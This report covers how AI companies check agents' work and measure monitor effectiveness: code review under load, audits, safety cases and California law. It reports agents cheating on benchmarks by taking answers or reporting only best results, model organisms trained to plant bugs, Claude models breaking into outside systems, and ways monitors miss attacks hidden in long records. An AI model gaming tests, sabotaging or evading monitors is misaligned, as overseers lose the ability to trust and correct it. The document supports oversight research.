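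The same announcement describes broader security work, most of which began before the July incidents. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and fewer accounts have permanent access to systems containing model weights or customer data. These limits apply whether or not a monitor has flagged anything.

On 9 October, Anthropic said it would cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). That rules out tests that need the live web, such as some search tests. OpenAI had already resumed frontier training without internet access on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments OpenAI built for this.

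Agents that do everyday work for staff are harder to isolate this way, because they often need access to systems that a sandbox would block. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, emphasizes sandboxes while models are in research, and alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using them.

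## How is agents' work checked for correctness, and when are checks raised?

An agent can keep to its permissions, report its work honestly and still be wrong. Suppose the agent in the crash example stops the crashes by making the training jobs skip any data file they can't read. Its small test job finishes, and the engineer merges the fix. But the unreadable files contain most of the French text in the training data, so the next model is bad at French. The agent did what the engineer asked and broke no rules, so a monitor that reads the trajectory has nothing to flag. Someone has to check the fix itself to catch the mistake.

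Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar gap in agents' research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and extra credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

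The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but their reasoning was poor. One tested a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. When Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and the code, they found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything to make their results look better. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when experiments didn't support them. The logs contained two other safety-relevant behaviours, but neither led to the rejections.

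Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written both papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, a monitor checking for dishonest research would probably have passed both.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update leaves "honest mistakes" out of its threat model, although the February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April rating of very low risk therefore doesn't cover errors like the skipped files. Anthropic acknowledges such errors and says its staff are familiar with Claude Mythos Preview writing vulnerable code, overclaiming research results, and making simple mistakes that make a safety measure look less promising than it is.

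### Automated tests

Tests are the easiest way to check output, because a company can run them on every change. Anthropic automatically tests new infrastructure code to make sure it doesn't break security rules. For example, if two machines should never be able to send each other traffic, a test checks that they can't.

A test only catches the failures its author thought of. In the crash example, a test that checks whether training starts would pass, while one that compares the number of files loaded with the number on disk would fail. If the agent writes the test as well as the fix, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

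Agents can also try to score well on the test instead of doing the task. Anthropic had Claude agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen, Wen and Kirchner call these agents automated alignment researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Claude proposed a method, trained a model with it, measured the result on public benchmarks and tried again. A monitoring agent read each method before it ran, to enforce the project's rules.

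Anthropic learned that Claude could cheat by taking the test answers from a remote server, or by reporting only its best results. It then had Claude Opus 4.8 review about 1,600 transcripts, and the monitor flagged cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%). Some of these may be false alarms, since they are a model's judgements. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

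Even without cheating, repeated attempts at the same benchmark can produce a false success. In one run on deception, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, 150 of them will produce seven or eight apparent successes on average.

The remedy is to test the best-scoring method on something the agent has never seen. Anthropic did this with benchmarks it had withheld from Claude, and with models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had worked on. The best methods still worked. This is stronger evidence than a transcript with no sign of cheating, because a method that had succeeded only through stolen answers or luck would probably have failed these tests. But the benchmarks only approximate how models behave in real use, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

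### AI review of code changes

Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which others can read and comment on before it merges. Anthropic's automated reviewer looks for bugs, security flaws, and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. If the agent had described its fix as "stop crashes when loading data", a mismatch check might have caught the skipped files. The reviewer mainly covers infrastructure code, because researchers merge their own code into the main codebase less consistently.

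OpenAI automatically reviews every pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how the company trained its reviewer. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave a model only the changed lines and a little surrounding code. This was fast, but the model often missed how a change affected the rest of the code. OpenAI's reviewer can open the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further.

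OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision. Its reason is practical: engineers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth the reader's time, which they express as

value = *P*(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − *P*(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another ten minutes, partly because it makes the engineer less likely to read the next comment. The reviewer should then post a comment only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold that depends on how much harm the bug would do.

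| If the comment is right, it saves | Chance of being right needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes (a style problem) | 100% |
| 1 hour (an ordinary bug) | 21% |
| 100 hours (a ruined training run) | 0.25%, or one in 400 |

By this formula, a preference for precision makes sense for everyday code but not for code where one mistake could do serious damage. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between precision and recall with written instructions for a particular task, package or repository. The automated checks it uses when training models to write code prioritise recall, because no engineer has to read the false alarms.

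The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent had written entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on both. The gap could mean that more of its comments on AI-written code are wrong, or that engineers take less care with code they didn't write.

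In a test on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, OpenAI's AI code reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in Codex's. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster when it had less computing power. The test leaves out any bugs the earlier reviewer missed. Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and OpenAI says it watches for signs that the model is learning to get past its own checks.

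OpenAI worries that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious bug and the reviewer finds 60% of them. If the reviewer flags nothing in a change, the chance of a serious bug falls from 10% to about 4%. This is a useful reduction, but a team that merged 1,000 unflagged changes would still merge about 40 serious bugs.

According to OpenAI, which built it, the reviewer has prevented critical failures, and fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes.

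### Human review under strain

Anthropic says people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. The reviewed code includes the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Review has become harder to keep up with because merged code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. Someone who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would now need the whole working day, reviewing at the same pace.

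The best evidence of the effects of this kind of pressure comes from another company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly output reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. AI caused only part of that rise. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46.

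| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the firm had before the target, it had 310 afterward, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People wrote comments on more of them in total, about 65 compared with about 39 before, but the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

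He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This suggests that the firm had been reviewing some changes more closely than it needed to, or that its AI reviewers made up for some of the lost attention. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed. For example, the skipped files would not count as a reversed change until someone traced the bad French to them.

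Studies of open-source code also find a lot of AI-written work with no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests by agents in popular repositories had no recorded review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. These figures probably overstate how much work goes unreviewed, because a maintainer may read a change carefully without leaving a record.

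*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors. The repositories are presumably public, and the same organisations may be stricter with internal code.

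Research is harder to review than code. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, where each run by AI agents produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Reading 200 of them at 12 minutes each would take a full working week. Researchers who did look through the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

### Repeating the work

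A company can also have someone redo the work without seeing the first answer. In the crash example, a second agent might trace the crashes to damaged files and repair them instead of skipping them. The engineer would see the disagreement and know to look more closely. This roughly doubles the work, so it suits results that a lot of later work will depend on.

As with two monitors, agreement between the two attempts is reassuring only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents' errors may be more alike than people's because the agents share weights, data and training processes. It adds that training pushes models away from mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

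There is some evidence that agents think alike. In Anthropic's project, 98% of the methods Claude proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Switching to another company's model may not help much. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold, they saw nearly all the same kinds of failure. This suggests that two agents from different companies can share the same poor judgement, though it doesn't mean the second would reach the same false conclusion. For an important research result, a person should probably choose the method for at least one of the attempts.

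Their experiment also tested whether AI reviewers could spot the problem. The agents had AI models review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found most damaging, but listed them among minor ones. The agents added caveats to their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that always rejects would have given the same verdict, so the experiment can't show whether this one can recognise good work.

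### Auditing a random sample

Closely checking a random sample gives a company an estimate of how many errors its other checks miss. The estimate is rough when the sample is small. If people audit 50 of 900 changes and find no faults, up to about 50 of the 900 could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence level. This assumes that the auditors never miss a fault.

Anthropic has tried random sampling on its training data, though in this case not on its agents' work. *Previous goals*, the company's archive of former safety goals, says it reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training. It looked for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so by October 2026 the company no longer ran it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing.

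Stopping the audits may have been a reasonable way to save staff time, but a clean sample is evidence only about the period it came from. If the other checks get worse, a company that no longer samples may not notice. Smaller, regular audits would give some protection against this.

### Dividing 200 hours among 1,000 changes

A company with too few reviewers has to decide which changes they should read closely. The expected benefit of reviewing a change for *t* minutes is

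*p* × *c* × *r*(*t*),

where *p* is the chance that it contains an error nobody has noticed, *c* is what the error would cost, and *r*(*t*) is the chance that a review of that length finds it. Delegation tends to raise *p*. If an agent made nearly all the planning decisions, the first person to examine them may be the reviewer. A simple rule would therefore raise the level of checking with both delegation and the cost of error:

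| | An error would be cheap and easy to reverse | An error would be expensive or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| A person made most of the decisions | Tests and AI review | Tests, AI review and a second person who reads the change |
| An agent made most of the decisions | Tests, AI review and a random audit | A long human review, and a repeat of the work before anyone relies on it |

If the company has 200 hours to review 1,000 changes, an even split gives each change 12 minutes. Reviewers could instead spend an hour on each of the 100 riskiest changes, which leaves 6 minutes and 40 seconds for each of the other 900. That is about six seconds per line for a 66-line change, the median length of AI-written changes at the firm that He and colleagues studied.

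To compare the plans, assume that each of the 100 risky changes has a 10% chance of an error that wastes 100 hours, and each of the others has a 2% chance of an error that wastes 10 hours. Without review, these errors would waste 1,180 hours on average, 1,000 of them from the risky changes. Assume also that *r*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/20), so a 12-minute review finds 45% of errors, an hour-long review finds 95%, and a review of 6 minutes 40 seconds finds 28%.

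The uneven plan depends on a score that picks out the risky changes, so the table also shows what happens if the score is wrong.

| Plan | Risky changes that get an hour | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes for every change | None | 532 hours |
| Uneven, with a perfect score | 100 | 1,001 hours |
| Uneven, with a score that finds half the risky changes | 50 | 675 hours |
| Uneven, with a score no better than chance | 10 | 413 hours |
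| Uneven, with a score that misses every risky change | 0 | 348 hours |

If the score is perfectly accurate, the uneven plan prevents nearly twice as much loss as the even split for the same staff time. It does better only if the score finds at least 29 of the 100 risky changes. The numbers are invented, and the break-even point depends on them, but any plan that takes time away from low-scoring changes can do worse than an even split if the score misses too many risky ones.

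The bottom row is plausible. If the score relies on the agent's description of its own change, an agent that misunderstands the change will also misreport the risk. For example, it might write "Skip unreadable files", which sounds like a minor repair. A score that treats every "yes" from an engineer as a human decision would also rate the most heavily delegated sessions as safe.

A small audit can reveal an unreliable risk score. Suppose the company spends 20 of the 200 hours reviewing 20 random changes from the low-scoring group. If the score sorted changes perfectly by risk, the company's reviews would prevent only about five fewer hours of loss. Twenty changes are too few to measure the error rate, but reviewers can also judge whether each change belonged in the low-risk group. If the score were no better than chance, about one in ten would not belong there, and the audit would have an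 88% chance of including at least one of these misplaced changes.

### What companies have put in writing

OpenAI has documented that AI reviews every pull request and that teams can adjust how strict the review is. Anthropic has documented that code goes through tests, AI review, and human review before it enters the company's shared codebases. In April 2026, Anthropic said it did not trust Claude in any critical part of its research and development without checks such as human review and validation of important results. It expected this to change as models became more reliable.

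These commitments set a minimum level of checking but include no rule for raising it as people hand over more work to agents. The February Risk Report's warning about critical safety work that no expert reviews closely is closer to such a rule, but it is a reason to reconsider the risk rating and doesn't specify which changes reviewers should read.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, says that staff increasingly rely on models to write high-stakes code. As of 5 May 2026, its goals included moving towards the "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, but they did not include a rule for allocating human review based on what is delegated or how much harm an error could cause.

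A former Anthropic goal linked checking to delegation. It required an alignment audit, which looks for harmful tendencies in a model, for certain internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The audit could come after a temporary deployment, and it would examine the model's behaviour, not whether its research was correct. Anthropic retired the goal in that form on 19 October while it considered which goals work best for alignment.

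The rest of the rule, including a risk score, set review times and a regular audit of low-scoring work, is only a proposal. He et al. recommend some of the same steps. They want companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how closely, decide in advance which changes can merge without human involvement, and track the code that people no longer read. They leave open how to divide reviewers' attention and how much a person needs to understand before code ships.

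## How can anyone tell whether the monitoring works?

A monitor's flags can't show how many bad actions it misses. To estimate that, a company has to test the monitor on cases already known to be bad and count how many it flags. Real cases are scarce, so companies write many of their test cases themselves. In the earlier example, where one trajectory in 100,000 was bad, staff would have to read 10 million trajectories to collect 100 bad ones.

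GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic test transcripts, which are written to contain harmful behaviour. In the crash example, a tester could take the record of the job, add a step in which the agent sends a colleague's token to an outside server, and check whether the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 such transcripts, its recall on them is 90%. Its recall on real sabotage could be much lower, because an agent attempting sabotage might hide the step better than the tester did.

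### Anthropic's catch rates

For its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic collected test cases in several ways. It told a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual refusals, to play a misaligned character and write out its reasoning about high-stakes work. It used attempts from SHADE-Arena, the test in which a model pursues a harmful side task. It also used model organisms, which are models researchers trained to misbehave. Staff wrote some attacks, and a few transcripts came from real incidents inside the company.

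The completion-only monitor, which reads what the agent writes but not what it was told, flagged all three model organisms. It also flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations that Anthropic had picked for their stealth. Removing the passages where the agent openly discussed its side task did not lower the rate, which was 97%. But the monitor flagged only 72% of single pieces of synthetic reasoning.

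Part of that gap arises because a conversation contains many completions, and one flag is enough to catch the conversation. If the monitor had an independent 72% chance of flagging each bad completion, it would catch 92% of conversations with two of them and 98% of those with three. Anthropic also found that the monitor sometimes missed cases where the model considered a bad action, then decided against it. Merely considering an action such as borrowing a token does no harm, but the company would still like to know about it.

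The prompt-reading monitor went through more tests. The table compares its early version, which gave a verdict immediately, with the version that reasons first. LinuxBench and MonitorBench are sets of test cases for AI monitors.

| Test | Immediate verdict | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks written by staff in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
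| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, agent without extended thinking | 89% | 94% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, agent with extended thinking | 94% | 97% |
| 69 runs of a small LinuxBench in which Claude Mythos Preview achieved its hidden aim | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench's hard cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 68% | 63% |
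| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |

The LinuxBench row is probably the most useful because it leaves out attacks that would have failed anyway. The early monitor missed about 21 of the 69 successful attacks, and the later one missed about five.

The real incidents are the closest to what the monitor has to catch in practice, and the later version did worse on them than on almost anything else. But seven cases are too few to prove much. Catching five of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 29% to 96%, at the 95% confidence level. The cases may also be unusual, since someone had to notice them before they could be used as tests.

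The last two rows suggest that a monitor can miss a bad action inside a long record. Anthropic points out that the final row is less like its real system, which runs the monitor many times during a job and so usually reads an action before another 200,000 tokens follow it. The row is more relevant to a company whose monitor reads each trajectory once, at the end.

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the pipeline and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic believes its monitor catches a high share of most kinds of misaligned behaviour by a coding agent, except sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse work than it could. It also acknowledges that its defences depend to a significant extent on agents not knowing how those defences work, so the catch rates describe only agents without that knowledge.

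One of the model organisms shows why monitoring is useful even when a company tests its models thoroughly before using them. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after someone had used it several times with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem because it didn't include those conditions, but the monitoring detected the bugs. However, Anthropic hadn't trained this model to hide what it was doing, and a model that did hide its sabotage might have evaded both.

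### What employees reported

OpenAI also says that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This test uses real behaviour, so it avoids the main weakness of synthetic transcripts. However, GovAI objects that it shows little if employees notice only obvious cases.

Suppose a company's agents produce 100 bad trajectories in a month, 40 of them obvious and 60 subtle. Employees report 20 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The monitor catches all 40 obvious ones and 6 subtle ones. It has flagged 100% of what employees reported, but its recall is only 46%.

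The number of reports matters too. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor flagged them all, its recall on cases of that kind could still be as low as 74%. With 100 reports, all flagged, the lower limit rises to 97%. However many reports there are, they would not help measure its recall on the subtle cases.

A company learns more from the comparison if it also checks whether staff had already noticed the serious problems the monitor found. If they had noticed all of them, the monitor would be adding very little. Anthropic's pipeline found several instances of dishonesty by Claude Mythos Preview that nobody had otherwise detected, so it does find some things people miss.

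Anthropic did something similar with its cyber evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after finding a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real outside system. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring about cases that resemble those four, but it is little evidence that the search would catch an intrusion that left no recognisable address in the transcript.

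### Multiplying the stages

A monitor's catch rate is only one part of the chance that a company finds out about a bad action. The monitor has to receive the action in the first place. Later, a filter has to keep the flag, and a reviewer has to recognise the problem. The overall chance is

*P*(caught) = *P*(monitored) × *P*(flagged, if monitored) × *P*(kept, if flagged) × *P*(escalated, if kept).

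Suppose a company monitors 50% of its agent activity. Its monitor flags 80% of the bad actions it reads, the filter keeps 70% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of the bad cases they see. Reviewers would then escalate only about 25% of all bad actions, even though none of these rates looks disastrous by itself.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left out of 1,000 bad actions | Overall share caught if this step were perfect |
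|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor receives the action | 50% | 500 | 50% |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 400 | 32% |
| The filter keeps the flag | 70% | 280 | 36% |
| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 252 | 28% |

A company that published only the 80% would mislead readers about the system, and might also focus on improving the wrong part of it. A perfect monitor would raise the overall figure by only about six percentage points, while complete coverage would double it.

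The formula requires each rate to apply to the cases that remain after the previous step. If a company tests its monitor on subtle attacks and its filter on crude ones, it can't simply multiply the two results.

A 25% chance of catching each attempt may be good enough if an agent misbehaves repeatedly. With ten independent attempts, the company would have a 94% chance of catching at least one. But coverage usually depends on where an agent runs, so the attempts may not be independent. If half of all agents work entirely in places the company doesn't monitor, the chance of catching an agent picked at random is about 50% after ten attempts, and more attempts won't raise it. Anthropic argues that its model is unlikely to know about the gaps in its monitoring, so they are more like a fixed cut in recall than a weakness the model would exploit. That supports using an average coverage figure, but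 a researcher's set-up may still happen to keep every step of a job outside the monitor.

GovAI argues that outsiders can't assess the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. It recommends that companies:

1. report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what share of synthetic attack transcripts the pipeline sends to human review;
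3. report what share of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make their synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of bad actions caught, because the second figure already combines the monitor with the filter. In the example, the figures would be 50%, 56% and 90%, which gives 25%. This result also depends on how realistic the synthetic attacks are. If the monitor catches 80% of synthetic attacks but would catch only 40% of real ones, the company reports catching 25% of bad actions but actually catches 13%.

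The calculation doesn't include how long it takes to detect an attack, but detection is more useful when it comes sooner. A company that learns about a leaked password after five minutes can probably change it before anyone uses it, but after three months it may have to assume that someone already has.

### Does the August 2026 Risk Report meet the recommendations?

Anthropic comes closest to publishing what GovAI asks for on coverage. Its August report provides most of this information as sampling rates, but readers can't combine the rates into an overall share.

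Anthropic has also made progress in testing what happens after a flag. In April, it mixed the five staff-written attacks into a day of real traffic, and the pipeline brought four of them to researchers' attention. GovAI's complaint that Anthropic doesn't report how often test transcripts make it through the full pipeline is therefore slightly too strong. But five transcripts make a very small test, and the result is compatible with a true rate between 28% and 99%.

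About half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent scaffolds reach the prompt-reading monitor. If the pipeline then brings 80% of the bad cases among them to a researcher, the researcher sees about 40% of all bad cases. Given the uncertainty in the small test, the figure could be anywhere from 14% to 50%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from April and July and leaves out what the completion-only monitor would catch by itself.

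The August report gives mixed results for the filter. According to Zvi, the first stage mostly did very well. The second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the tests it also discarded most of the true flags. In April, the second stage had removed 95% of flags, a factor of 20.

A stricter filter can still be a reasonable choice. In the earlier example, the monitor correctly flagged 90 bad trajectories and raised about 10,000 false alarms. A filter like the one in August would leave about 54 of the false alarms. If it kept 45% of the true flags, reviewers would see about 94 cases, about 40 of them bad, which one person could read in a day. They would never see the other 50 bad cases. Zvi thinks this is probably acceptable if the filter loses cases more or less at random, since a repeated problem would still show up, but he worries that the losses might follow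 a pattern. For instance, a filter that always dismissed the use of borrowed tokens as harmless would hide that behavior however often agents repeated it.

There is less evidence about how well the reviewers themselves perform. In April, Anthropic said it had not evaluated how well its investigations catch misaligned models. Neither Zvi nor ai.rud.is mentions any such test in the August report. The test would be simple to run: the company could add synthetic transcripts to the 50 or so that people read each week and see which ones they escalate. Adding one a week would produce about 50 results in a year.

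The best public evidence on detection time comes from incidents. Casar points out in his follow-up letter that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking only two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident, found in August, dated from January, so it went undetected for about seven months. These incidents happened in cyber evaluations, which Anthropic's ordinary offline monitoring mostly didn't cover. They show how long a problem can go undetected outside the monitored area, not how long detection takes inside it.

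Anthropic's tests are fairly varied. They include real incidents and successful attacks by a current model, which makes them more realistic than invented transcripts alone would be. But nobody has seen a current model carry out a deliberate sabotage campaign inside an AI company, so nobody can check how closely the tests resemble one.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

All these tests assume that the monitor is switched on, and a company can be wrong about that for months. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, for example, didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026.

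The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so the company saw no flags, just as it would have if contractors had never asked about anything dangerous.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. The Next Web reports that many of these vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

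Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors try to get harmful answers, and the other 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

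The red-teaming exercises could have exposed the fault much earlier. The testers sent hundreds of dangerous requests through the affected route, as a test of the classifiers would. If someone had checked the log of flags for those requests, they would have found it empty. The testers may have expected the filters to be off, or been interested only in how the model answered.

Counting flags might also have helped. The 1,197 transcripts come to about 25 a week, so even one week with no flags would have been very suspicious. Anthropic would have needed a separate count for the feedback platforms, because flags from other traffic would have hidden the gap in a company-wide total. It would also have needed an idea of how many flags to expect. An alarm for sudden drops would not have gone off, because the classifiers had never worked on this traffic and so there was no earlier, higher count to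 compare with.

The most reliable check is to send known bad cases through every route regularly and raise an alarm if no flag comes back. A few cases are enough, because a working monitor that catches 90% of them has a one in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row. The test cases have to pass through the same settings as real traffic. For example, a test on Anthropic's main platform would have passed throughout those eleven months.

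Agent monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing, as in the case of the deleted jobs. Anthropic concluded from the contractor lapse that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published while the classifiers were still off, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August, the lapse led the company to raise its risk rating for that earlier period from very low to low. Readers of the February report, including an outside expert who had only the report to go on, could not have discovered the error at the time.

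### Outside reviewers

METR has examined Anthropic's risk reports with different levels of access. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. This shows that an outside reviewer can publicly reject a company's reasoning while depending on the company for information, although this review wasn't about monitoring.

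The review of the August report's section on misalignment is more relevant, because that section contains the monitor tests, but the review is much less extensive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi writes that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

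A review like this can find gaps in an argument, but a reviewer has to look at the system to find a classifier that is off when the company believes it is on.

Anthropic gave one of its own models more access than it gave METR for this review. An instance of Claude Mythos 5 could search internal Slack channels, documents and code to check a draft of the August report's misalignment section for omissions. The check took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, Claude noted its own conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful, but said one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected to Anthropic's complete redaction of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. They're useful, but a model reviewing a case about its own trustworthiness can't replace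 an independent human reviewer.

Anthropic's governance rules also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it, and Zvi argues that the Trust should do so next time.

The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do their review before Anthropic set out its new terms for independent evaluators, and didn't have the access those terms describe. They expect conditions to be different in future.

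An evaluator inside the company could do much of what GovAI wants. They could send their own test transcripts through the pipeline without warning the team that runs it, read a random sample of what the monitor didn't flag, and compare the logs with a list of every place agents run. Whether the commitments lead to this depends partly on whether evaluators can choose what to examine and whether the company can block what they publish.

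Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. Anthropic found the evaluation transcripts that its first search had missed, along with the fourth incident, while preparing files for METR, before METR had examined anything. Anthropic had to assemble a complete set, which the earlier, faster search had not required.

### Safety cases before training

Reviews of risk reports usually come months after a company starts using a model. OpenAI's September proposal would move some of the checking earlier by requiring a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them.

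For monitoring, this would mean defending specific numbers for a specific run. A company-wide coverage figure of 99.9% would be little use if that run fell in the other 0.1%. If the case depends on catching an agent that reaches the internet, the company would need to show that the monitor covers every machine in the run, that it catches realistic attempts, and that someone can stop the run in time. It would also have to explain why an agent couldn't do serious harm before a person looked into it, which took up to 18 minutes in OpenAI's September incident.

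Writing the argument down also lets reviewers challenge it before the run begins. But a company that approves its own safety case can repeat its mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic could have sincerely written a case that relied on its biological-weapons classifiers, because it believed they were working. Requiring every safeguard named in the case to pass a live test shortly before the run would have helped more than a better-written argument.

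### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must cover risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It doesn't require companies to report how much agent activity they monitor or how many test attacks they catch.

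Each company also decides what to commit to in its framework. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted by Zvi, says the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. SB 53 requires companies to explain their approach to internal risk, but a vague explanation gives regulators little to enforce. Even the state requirements may not last, because Calvin says a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

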